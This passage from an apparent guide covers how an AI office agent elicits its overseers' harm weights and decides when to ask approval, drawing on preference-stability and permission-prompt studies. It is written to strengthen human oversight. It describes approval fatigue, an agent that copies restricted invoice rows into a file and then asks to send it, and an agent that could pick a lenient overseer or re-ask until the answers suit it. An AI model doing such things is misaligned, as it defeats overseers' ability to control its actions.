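Answers changed most when a person's own weights gave the two patients similar scores. The number of differences between the patients isn't enough to explain the changes, since people were 99% stable on an easy scenario in which all five features differed. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason either. The second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in less than 2% of cases. They also spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one scenario.

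This is a problem for an agent, because it needs close comparisons to estimate an exchange rate precisely. For example, a manager may always say that losing 40 hours is worse than exposing 100 records and less bad than exposing 1,000. From those stable answers, the agent can conclude only that losing an hour is as bad as exposing between 2.5 and 25 records.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed about 74% of the time. This gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each. When the researchers simulated a person who followed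 fixed rules perfectly, the single-session models still agreed only about 88% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could therefore come from having too few answers per model.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, used eight features and up to five sessions. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed between 6% and 20% of their answers, depending on the scenario. Answers were less stable among people who took more features into account and, to a smaller extent, among those who took longer to decide.

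The follow-up also tested how well models could predict held-back answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people with unstable answers and unstable models than for people who were stable in both respects. That is partly true by definition, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that changes at random. But for the unstable group, models trained on one session usually became less accurate over time, which suggests that some people's priorities were drifting. An agent should therefore hold back the latest session as well as a random sample of answers, because a random sample mixes old and new answers and can hide the drift.

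Some participants gradually relied more on the feature they considered most important. They may have grown tired, in which case an agent should discount their later answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer those answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone rarely show which happened, so the agent has to ask for reasons as well.

### When reversals are more than chance

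Suppose the agent asks the manager 20 questions in two wordings each, over several sessions. If the wording has no effect, the two answers to a question will disagree as often as if the agent had repeated the same wording, which is 25.5% of the time at a 15% error rate. The agent should expect about five reversals. It would see eight or more by chance about 11% of the time, so eight is weak evidence of a framing effect. Ten would be stronger evidence, because ten or more would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

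These figures depend on the error rate. If the true rate is 20%, ten or more reversals will happen by chance about 7% of the time. The agent should therefore repeat some questions unchanged before it tries new wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to estimate one person's consistency. At two repeats per session, the office agent would need eight to ten sessions.

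The direction of the reversals can be more informative than their number. If the wording has no effect, a reversal is equally likely to go either way, whatever the error rate. Suppose that in all eight reversals, the manager called the lost hours worse when the question mentioned losing time and less bad when it mentioned saving time. The probability that all eight would go the same way by chance is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.8%, so they are better evidence of framing than ten reversals in mixed directions.

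A developer can also compare two groups of managers, each of which sees one wording. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / shift²

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If managers' weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting a shift of 0.05 in the average requires about 141 people per group. Detecting a shift of 0.03, which was enough to change the decision about the archive move, requires about 392 per group.

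Asking each person the question in both wordings takes far fewer people, because differences between people no longer matter. If one answer is typically off by 0.06, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of about 0.085, and about 23 people are enough to detect a shift of 0.05. This assumes that the wording affects everyone equally and that people don't remember their first answer. One manager could supply the 23 pairs instead, but that might take years of scheduled sessions, and the manager's priorities could change in the meantime.

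### Four kinds of response

Once the agent knows an answer is unstable, it has to classify the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four categories for the ratings developers use in RLHF. In an office, those categories would look like this.

| Kind of response | Example in the office | Typical sign | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The manager has no opinion but fills in a number to finish the form | Answers vary widely when the agent repeats the question | Leave the answer out |
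| Constructed preference | The manager works out a weight from whatever the question brings to mind | Answers change with the wording | Improve the question and use the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The manager misreads the scale | A larger leak gets a lower rating than a smaller one | Fix the form |
| Genuine preference | The manager has a settled view | Answers agree across the tests | Use the answer |

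To see how common each kind is among unstable ratings, the researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which someone scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

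The categories seem useful, but the counts depend on the researchers' judgment. The researchers called a response a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it's unsurprising that every unstable rating of a greeting ended up in that category. The 44 cases also exclude stable ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

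A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI system would be. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of it.

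Framing may explain less of this than the researchers suggest. The average ratings of the two reactor requests differed by about 15 points, but the averages in the other two pairs were almost identical. In those pairs, the individual differences must have largely cancelled out, which is what random error would produce. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the data can't distinguish framing effects from random error.

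### Whether to drop inconsistent people

The researchers also tested the effect of filtering out the less consistent raters, which changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half made the verdicts stricter. An appendix compares simulated five-rater panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn from only one group. Using only the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent ones changed 11. These results don't show which verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

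One objection is that filtering excludes people who find the questions hard or have mixed views. The kidney studies support this objection, since answers changed most in close cases and among people who considered more features. A filter could remove some of the most thoughtful participants and keep those who follow one simple rule. Goldin and Reck's pension data also showed that people whose choices depend on how a question is framed can want different things from those whose choices don't.

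The measure behind the 18.6% figure makes this concern more serious. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they would vary in random groups of that person's ratings. It didn't compare repeated answers to the same question. Someone who rates mild privacy requests at 20 and serious ones at 90 can therefore look less consistent than someone who rates every privacy request at about 90, even though the first person may just be drawing finer distinctions.

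Ghafouri and colleagues reply that keeping a rating that reflects no opinion doesn't respect anyone's values, and that a developer may mistake noise for diversity. This argument is convincing for ratings of greetings, but less so for ratings of difficult trade-offs. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

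Filtering could change decisions in the office too. Suppose three overseers share responsibility for the agent. One values an hour at $75, another at $80, and the third gives answers from $30 to $60 that average $45. The average for all three is about $67, which puts the archive move at $967. Without the third overseer, the average is $77.50 and the move comes to $1,075, so the agent would have to ask for approval. Excluding the third overseer may be called data cleaning, but it settles a disagreement about values. The agent should keep that person's answers, record how much they vary, and leave out only the individual answers that turn out to be mistakes or guesses.

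If an agent with a single manager filtered questions instead of people, it would remove the close comparisons and leave the easy ones, which provide little information about the exchange rate.

### Separating a weight from a bias

A choice model can use all of the manager's answers, including the inconsistent ones. Suppose each question asks whether losing some hours is worse than exposing some records, and p is the probability that the manager says the lost hours are worse. The model is

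log(p / (1 − p)) = s × [(v + f × F + o × O + a × A) × hours − records]

In this formula, v is the number of exposed records that are as bad as one lost hour, and s measures how sharply the answers change with the amounts. F is 1 for one wording and −1 for the other, O is 1 if the hours come first in the question and −1 if they come second, and A is 1 for a high starting value and −1 for a low one. The terms f, o and a measure how strongly the frame, order and anchor affect the answers.

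For example, if v is 15, s is 0.02 and there is no bias, the manager will call 40 lost hours worse than 500 exposed records about 88% of the time. At 600 records, the manager will be equally likely to choose either. The agent fits the model by finding the parameter values that make the recorded answers most likely.

The agent can't estimate a bias if it never varies the feature that causes it. Suppose every question uses the wording about losing hours, so that F is always 1, and the answers imply that an hour is as bad as 15 records. If the agent ignores order and anchors for now, the data show only that

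v + f = 15

The manager might have a v of 15 with no bias, 12.5 with a bias of 2.5, or 10 with a bias of 5. All three combinations give the same probability for every answer, so the agent couldn't tell them apart even with ten thousand answers to questions worded this way.

If the agent also asks about saving hours, and those answers imply 10 records per hour, then v − f = 10. Solving the two equations gives v = 12.5 and a bias of f = 2.5. At $5 per record, an hour comes to $62.50 and the archive move to $925.

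This solution still assumes that the two wordings push the manager equally far in opposite directions, because the agent coded them as 1 and −1. If the agent treated the wording about saving hours as neutral, with F equal to 0, then v would be 10 and the archive move would come to $800. The agent can tell from the answers that there is a gap of five records between the wordings, but not where the manager's unbiased view lies, if there is one.

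The agent must also avoid changing two features together. Suppose the manager's answers would imply these values.

| Wording | Hours mentioned first | Hours mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
| Losing hours | 16 records | 14 records |
| Saving hours | 11 records | 9 records |

With all four versions, the agent can see that the wording makes a difference of five records and the order a difference of two. If it always mentioned the hours first when asking about losing them and second when asking about saving them, it would see only two figures, 16 and 9, and couldn't tell how much of the seven-record gap came from the wording and how much from the order.

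One manager may not give enough answers to estimate this many terms. A developer could estimate the average biases from many managers and use each manager's own answers to estimate v. But the average may not fit a particular manager, and measures of how strongly anchors affect an individual are unreliable.

### Undoing a bias with a formula

If the agent knows how a bias works, it can try to calculate the answer that the manager would have given without it. For the equalizing bias, if k is the strength of the pull towards the equal share, then

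true weight = (stated weight − k × equal share) / (1 − k)

With a k of 0.5, stated weights of 0.417, 0.317 and 0.267 become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

To find k, the agent needs answers from two layouts with different equal shares. In the earlier example, the manager gave records 0.417 in a list of three harms, where the equal share is 1/3. When the form grouped the other two harms together, the equal share was 1/2 and the manager gave records 0.5. The equal share rose by 1/6 and the answer rose by 0.083, so k is 0.083 / (1/6), or 0.5. The model in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* also uses two such layouts.

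The correction magnifies random errors. With a k of 0.5, dividing by 1 − k doubles any error in the stated weight. Small errors in the answers also affect the estimate of k. If the manager had given records a weight of 0.52 in the grouped layout instead of 0.5, k would be 0.62 and the corrected weight about 0.55.

Correcting for a bias that isn't there can do more harm than leaving a real bias uncorrected. Suppose the manager's stated weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are already accurate, and the agent applies a k of 0.5 from a study of students. The weights become 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. An hour then seems worth $200 and a record $20, and the archive move comes to $2,600 instead of $1,050.

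Goldin and Reck raise a more general problem with this approach. Several models of a bias may fit the same choices but imply different preferences, and sometimes even a fully specified model isn't enough to recover what people want. An agent should therefore use a correction only if it has measured the bias in this manager, and report the uncorrected weights alongside the corrected ones. A corrected weight below zero is a clear sign that the model doesn't fit.

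### Reconciling two methods

The agent can also try to reduce the disagreement by giving the manager practice. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* (Anderson and Clemen, 2013) describes a three-step process. People first train by applying a set of values they are given to judgments unrelated to the real decision. They then practise the same techniques on a familiar decision of their own, and finally use them on the problem at hand.

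Anderson and Clemen tried this with two managers of oyster habitats to reduce the prominence effect, which is people's tendency to give the most important attribute extra weight when making choices. The managers' final weights appeared to be free of it. But with only two people, it is hard to know whether the process removed the effect or these managers would never have shown it.

The office manager's answers have the same problem, because a record came to $5 in the trade-off questions and $7.50 in the choices. The agent could first ask the manager to apply some invented values, such as $20 for a late parcel and $50 for a damaged one. The manager could then compare two phone contracts by price and reliability before returning to the records. If the two methods still disagreed, the agent would show the manager both figures and what each implies.

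Experiments on how people react to their own inconsistencies give some idea of how overseers may react to theirs. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Many changed their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake only if the person wouldn't maintain it after understanding what the rule and the choice imply.

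People might also revise their choices just to please the experimenter. The experiment checked for this by including control rules that were the opposite of the standard ones. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the results one rule at a time. For only two of the six rules, they found convincing evidence that people were more willing to revise in favour of the standard rule than its opposite. One is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other is that adding an option the person doesn't want shouldn't change their choice among the rest. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effects were smaller.

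Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to recognize violations of the other rules, several of which involve compound lotteries. The manager would probably see the problem with calling a leak worse than lost time, lost time worse than wasted money, and wasted money worse than the same leak. The manager may find it harder to see a conflict between two choices about small probabilities, and may not consider it a mistake even after an explanation.

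### Reporting an interval

If the tests and the manager's second thoughts don't settle the value of an hour, the agent should record an interval instead of a single figure, wide enough to cover both the difference between frames and the random error within each one. Suppose one frame gives $75, the other gives $50, and random error could move either figure by $10. The interval runs from $40 to $85, which puts the archive move between $700 and $1,150.

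Four times as many answers would halve the random error and shrink the interval to between $45 and $80. But more answers in the same two wordings can't make it narrower than $50 to $75. An agent that pooled all the answers and reported $62.50 with a small margin of error would hide the remaining uncertainty.

The agent can also ask fewer questions by accepting intervals instead of exact weights. *Preference Programming* reviews methods that work with incomplete information about preferences, and argues that they can do better than conventional analysis when eliciting preferences takes a lot of time or effort. The manager might say only that the weight on records is between 0.45 and 0.55, on hours between 0.25 and 0.35, and on money between 0.15 and 0.25. The weights must still sum to 1, so they can't all be at their highest. The archive move's loss score then ranges from 0.094, with weights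 of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, to 0.117, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

An interval can still miss the right answer if every version of the question shares a bias. Goldin and Reck show that this can happen in groups too. In their privacy example, 40% of customers allow the use of their data under one default and 65% under the other. If the default only pulls people towards itself, the share who want to allow it lies between those two figures. Without that assumption, most people may prefer one option even though a majority picks the other under every observed frame.

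### When to ask the manager again

The agent should take an inconsistency back to the manager if it is larger than random error would explain, it affects a decision, and the manager can reasonably be expected to resolve it. The difference between $50 and $75 an hour meets the second condition, because the archive move comes to $800 or $1,050 depending on the rate. The difference would not matter for a $200 subscription that puts no records or hours at risk.

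The agent could write: "When I asked about losing hours, your answers came to $75 an hour. When I asked about saving them, they came to $50. Which figure would you use, or does it depend on something?" It should choose at random which figure to mention first, and it shouldn't recommend either. If the manager settles on one figure and gives a reason, the agent can replace both with that figure. If the manager says it depends on the time of year, the agent needs to include the season in the formula.

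Sometimes the agent should keep the inconsistency as uncertainty. The manager may have no view, or may see the conflict and stand by both answers. In either case, if the agent keeps asking, the manager could give a number only to end the conversation. After one attempt to resolve the conflict, the agent should keep the interval until the next scheduled session unless the manager brings up the subject.

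The firm should also decide in advance when the agent may ask overseers to reconsider their answers, and apply the same conditions to strict and lenient answers. If the agent asked them to reconsider only strict answers, it would lower the average, just as it would by rerunning only the strict sessions.

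## Using the weights when the agent acts

The agent's weights will be slightly wrong even after they have been tested and reconsidered. For most actions the error makes no difference, but for some it determines whether anyone reviews the action before the agent takes it.

### What a small error does

The archive move scores 0.105 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the agent asks. If the session had produced 0.55 for records and 0.25 for hours, the score would have been

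0.55 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0935

and the agent would have gone ahead. A manager with these weights cares more about leaks but hears less about this move, because it uses up 25% of the range for hours and only 2% of the range for records. Each 0.01 of weight that moves from hours to records lowers the score by 0.0023, so a shift of 0.022 is enough to change the decision. It would take a shift of 0.033 from hours to money, or 0.063 from money to records.

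The agent can run this calculation on any action. A $200 subscription that risks nothing else would score only 0.10 even if money had all the weight, so no error in the weights matters in that case.

Errors in the agent's forecasts can do as much damage as errors in the weights. If the chance of broken links were 23% instead of 25%, the archive move would score 0.099 with the original weights. An agent that records its weights as intervals should therefore do the same for any probability it is unsure of.

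### Asking when the interval crosses the threshold

If the manager gives only intervals for the weights, as in the earlier example, the archive move scores between 0.094 and 0.117. As with two conflicting answers, the agent should go ahead only if the highest score is no more than the threshold. The threshold falls within this range, so the agent should ask.

The idea comes from decision support. *UCP-Networks* (2013) describes earlier methods that used limits on the weights to check whether one option was best whatever the exact values, and collected more preferences if none was. It adds a rule for choosing when doubt remains, called minimax regret, which selects the option whose worst possible shortfall against the best alternative is smallest. Suppose the storage contract ends at midnight, nobody is available, and waiting would cost a $900 penalty. If the archive move has an expected loss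 of $700 to $1,150, moving could turn out $250 worse than waiting, while waiting could turn out only $200 worse than moving, so the agent should wait.

The interval rule produces extra requests. Suppose the agent proposes 400 actions a month. Of these, 300 are routine and score below 0.04, and the other 100 are spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.14.

| How far the highest score exceeds the central one | Requests a month | Extra requests | Extra time at two minutes each |
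|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 0 | 0 minutes |
| 10% | 49 | 9 | 18 minutes |
| 25% | 60 | 20 | 40 minutes |
| 50% | 73 | 33 | 66 minutes |

The routine actions never trigger a request, even in the last row. Narrowing the intervals from 25% to 10% would save 22 minutes a month, so an eight-minute session that achieved this would save more time in the first month than it took.

### The price of an extra request

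An agent that asks often takes up people's time, and they also pay less attention to its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers weren't risking their own files. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start. Still, a manager who sees 73 requests a month could easily get into the habit of approving them without enough attention.

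Some users stop using permission prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found 80 in which people had let the agent do everything without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how extra requests could make an agent less safe. In one version, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the agent referred 64% of its actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when it referred every action. These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve that Turan did not fit to real people, so they show only that the problem is possible.

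The office can do a similar calculation. Suppose 40 requests include four that the manager should refuse, and the manager spots 70% of those four, or 2.8 on average. If the interval rule raises this to 60 requests with five bad ones, the rule helps only if the manager spots more than 56% of the five, since 56% of five is also 2.8.

The content of each request can help keep that figure up. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. It copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. In an experiment with 80 volunteers, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt. The rate fell to 32.5% when they also saw the exact details of the action,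 the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps. It was 24.2% when the prompt linked the same facts into a statement of the consequence, though this further drop could be chance. That prompt also doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds.

A request about the archive move should therefore state the chance and size of each harm, any fixed rule that applies, and what earlier steps have done to the files.

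### Less scrutiny after being asked

Asking about priorities may make the manager less careful later. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

Each person made three decisions, and each decision came with three fixed requirements. The assistant's recommendation met all the requirements for one decision and broke one requirement for each of the other two. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

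| Result | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged, all responses | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, correct responses | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, responses that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |
| Described the broken requirement when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |

People accepted more responses when the assistant asked questions, and the increase was similar for good and bad responses. Part of the increase was reasonable, because without questions the assistant chose among the possible preferences at random. People then had more reason to want something different, and they more often asked for changes that were a matter of taste (19% of cases, against 11% with questions).

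Taste is a weaker explanation for where people missed errors. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response unchanged when the error was in a matter the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They described the error in 23% of cases when it was in a matter they had been asked about and 37% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange may make a matter feel settled, or that a recommendation may look well considered if it visibly follows a person's answer, but their experiment can't separate these explanations. People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant.

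In the office example, this suggests that a manager who has just explained how bad lost hours are might look less closely at a plan that protects the staff's time. If the plan moves the archive at a weekend but to a provider that a client's contract forbids, the manager could miss the breach. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen. The decisions were everyday ones with no real consequences, nobody stated risk weights, and people answered the questions moments before they saw the recommendation. The difference between the groups in reported errors, 30% against 38%, was also not statistically significant.

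Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied something closer to standing weights. In the experiment, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those that an automated reviewer passed to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other two groups.

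This comparison leaves out actions that the third group's rules had already blocked or allowed. When those are included, 60% of the unwanted actions went ahead in that group, so the omission explains only part of the gap. But recruitment was not fully random, and the experiment can't show why the rule-setters approved more.

Neither result is a reason to stop asking for weights. The agent should avoid telling the manager that a plan "follows your priorities", and should separately list the fixed rules the software has checked. Zheng and colleagues also suggest adding automatic checks on the matters an assistant has asked about.

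### Rules of thumb at the approval prompt

People who approve an agent's actions every day rarely seem to think in terms of weights. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to permission requests, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The last column of the table below shows where each consideration would enter the office agent's calculation.

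| Consideration | Survey response | Place in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can only read | 98% more likely to grant | Expected harm |
| It works in an isolated environment | 82% more likely to grant | Expected harm |
| The tool or vendor has earned trust | 57% more likely to grant | Probability of harm |
| It wants to delete files | 69% less likely to grant | Expected harm, including whether a backup exists |
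| The request doesn't fit the task | 67% less likely to grant | A separate check on what the overseer asked for |
| It wants sensitive data | 62% would never grant | A fixed rule |

Most of these considerations concern how likely or how large a harm is, and none of them measures how much one harm matters compared with another. Two people with identical weights could therefore respond differently because one works on a test copy and the other on live files. If the manager approves 30 folder moves on a test copy, the agent shouldn't conclude that the manager cares little about lost hours.

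Approvals can also reflect tiredness. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval doesn't by itself show that someone wants the agent to make the same decision for them in future. These findings rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, which may understate carelessness.

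An overseer's rules of thumb can reveal gaps in the weights. Suppose a manager gives lost hours a low weight but refuses every deletion, even of files that staff could recreate in ten minutes. The list of harms may be missing one, such as losing the only record of a decision, or the manager may want a fixed rule about deletion. The agent should ask which explanation is right before it changes any weight.

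### Showing what the weights would do

The manager may find it hard to say whether 0.3 is the right weight for hours, but can probably say whether the agent should have asked before taking a particular action. Yan suggests showing people representative actions before they choose a rule, and the agent can do the same with weights. Here are four past actions, scored with the current weights and with the alternative of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20.

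| Past action | Expected harm | Current weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the client archive | 20 records, 10 hours, $200 | 0.105, ask | 0.094, go ahead |
| Send the customer list to a mailing contractor | 180 records, 1 hour | 0.098, go ahead | 0.105, ask |
| Buy a software licence | 2 hours, $900 | 0.105, ask | 0.103, ask |
| Reformat the weekly report | 0.4 hours | 0.003, go ahead | 0.003, go ahead |

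The customer list might shock a manager. An expected exposure of 180 records could mean an 18% chance of exposing all 1,000, and with the current weights the agent would have taken that chance without telling anyone. The manager may then want a fixed rule about sending customer data outside the firm, which adjusting the weights would not provide.

Single decisions don't show an overseer the combined effect of the weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking which patient should receive an organ confuses what people want a system to achieve with how it should get there. In its method, people instead compare overall outcomes, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after transplant. The office agent could add a line of totals: "Last quarter, these weights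 would have sent you 120 requests and let through actions with a combined expected loss of 90 hours and 150 records."

The display of past actions should include a few near the threshold, because close decisions reveal the most about a person's trade-offs, as *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) also argues. It should also include some that a separate program picks at random. If the agent chose the actions, it could leave out embarrassing cases, and if they were all near the threshold, the display could miss an action that scored very low because its harm wasn't on the list. If the weights mishandle 10% of past actions, four random examples have a 34% chance of including at least one mishandled action, and 20 examples, spread over five sessions, have an 88% chance.

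Some evidence suggests that weights can pass a later test of this kind. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers learned people's weights by asking them to compare ways a rejected credit applicant could qualify. In a later session, 41 participants chose options based on their own weights over options that required the least change 80.2% of the time. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) found that a model's account of people's preferences predicted their other choices better after they edited it in plain language. Participants also judged the method's predictions to be more accurate than the alternatives, but that is weaker evidence, because people may approve of a profile that merely sounds like them.

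The display can also anchor the overseer's answer, because a label such as "go ahead" beside an action suggests one. As with draft weights, the agent should describe what it knew at the time, ask whether it should have sought approval, and only then reveal the score. It should also withhold the outcome, because knowing that a leak happened would make the original decision look worse.

The firm can measure the anchoring by showing the labels first for a random half of the actions. If the manager agrees with the weights 95% of the time when the label is visible and 75% when it is hidden, the labels are probably producing much of the agreement. The 75% is then the better guide to how well the weights match the manager's own judgment. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes about 50 actions in each half.

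### When to ask again

Weights that pass this test may be wrong six months later. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a coding agent that adapts how often it checks in, notes that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. Their preferences may change as they build trust, run into mistakes or move to tasks with different stakes. Priorities can even change during the questioning. A practitioner quoted in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) built a system for allocating resources and found that many stakeholders' priorities were very different by the end of the elicitation.

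The firm should decide in advance when the agent may ask new questions, so that it can't keep asking until the answers suit it. The periods in this table are rough choices for a small office.

| Occasion | What to ask | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of task or a new permission | Which harms to add, and their weights | Don't assume old weights fit the new task |
| A change of range | Whether the exchange rates still hold | Change the weights and the threshold together |
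| A new overseer | Everything | Hide the previous overseer's answers until the new one has finished |
| An incident | Fixed rules at once, weights now and again after a month | Apply both old and new weights in the meantime |
| Every three months | Two repeated questions and a set of past actions | Let the calendar set the date |

Weights need the most care after an incident. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had become more cautious just from reading "horror stories" about agents. A leak at the manager's own firm would probably have a stronger effect, and for a while the manager may give leaks too much weight. But the manager has also learned from the incident, for instance that a leak leads to three days of phone calls, and may be right to raise the weight permanently.

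The agent must also avoid counting the incident twice. Before the leak, the agent expected the archive move to leak 20 records, which came to $100 at $5 each. Suppose the agent now doubles its estimate of the chance of a leak, and the manager doubles the value of a record because leaks seem more common than anyone thought. The total becomes $400 (40 records at $10 each), but the higher chance alone justifies only $200. The agent can reduce this risk by asking the manager how bad a leak would be if it had already happened. If the manager still says $10 a month later and has a reason, the agent should use $10 instead of $5.

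The firm should also watch for signs that the manager has stopped reviewing requests closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving as often as before, or spend no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Either pattern is a reason to send fewer and clearer requests. While either pattern lasts, the agent shouldn't treat the manager's approvals as evidence about the weights.

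### More than one overseer

At many firms, several people will oversee the same agent, and they may disagree. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people what data they would let an AI assistant share. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses answers from 203 of those people, reports that preferences varied widely between people and that the same person would share a piece of data with one app but not another.

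Suppose the office manager values a lost hour at $100 and the firm's other partner values it at $30, while both value a record at $5. The archive move comes to $1,300 for the manager and $600 for the partner. If the agent averages their values, an hour is worth $65 and the move comes to $950, so the agent goes ahead without telling the manager. Averaging hides the disagreement, because two overseers who both said $65 would have produced the same figure.

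Over many decisions, the same people can keep losing. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that combine their weights into one rule for ranking options. If two camps have exactly opposite weights, averaging them always gives the larger camp's ranking. Overseers who all think leaks and lost hours are bad can't have opposite weights, so the danger is milder in an office. Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each person's weights as a direction and picks the direction with the smallest total squared angle to all of them. They prove that, if the options vary in a suitably symmetrical way, the resulting rule will agree with each camp on at least its proportional share of comparisons in the long run. In three real datasets, people's weights were similar enough that every method did well, and the methods differed in performance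 only when the researchers selected for more disagreement.

The agent can decide whether to ask without combining the overseers' weights, by scoring each action with each person's weights separately and asking if any score is above the threshold. For the archive move, it would ask the manager and mention that it could have proceeded under the partner's weights. This adds requests, but each goes only to the person whose weights triggered it. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the overseers should discuss it, because the manager may know about overtime costs that the partner has never seen.

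Overseers can also divide the work. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between people who check individual outputs as they appear, people who review a system's behaviour over weeks, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the office, the manager could approve single actions, the partner could review the quarterly totals, and an outside adviser could check the fixed rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that nobody should oversee an action they stand to gain from. This may be hard to arrange in a firm of six people.

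The firm still has to decide in advance whose answer stands if the manager refuses the archive move and the partner would approve it. It should not let the agent choose whom to ask, because the agent could then take each request to whichever overseer is more lenient about the harm involved.
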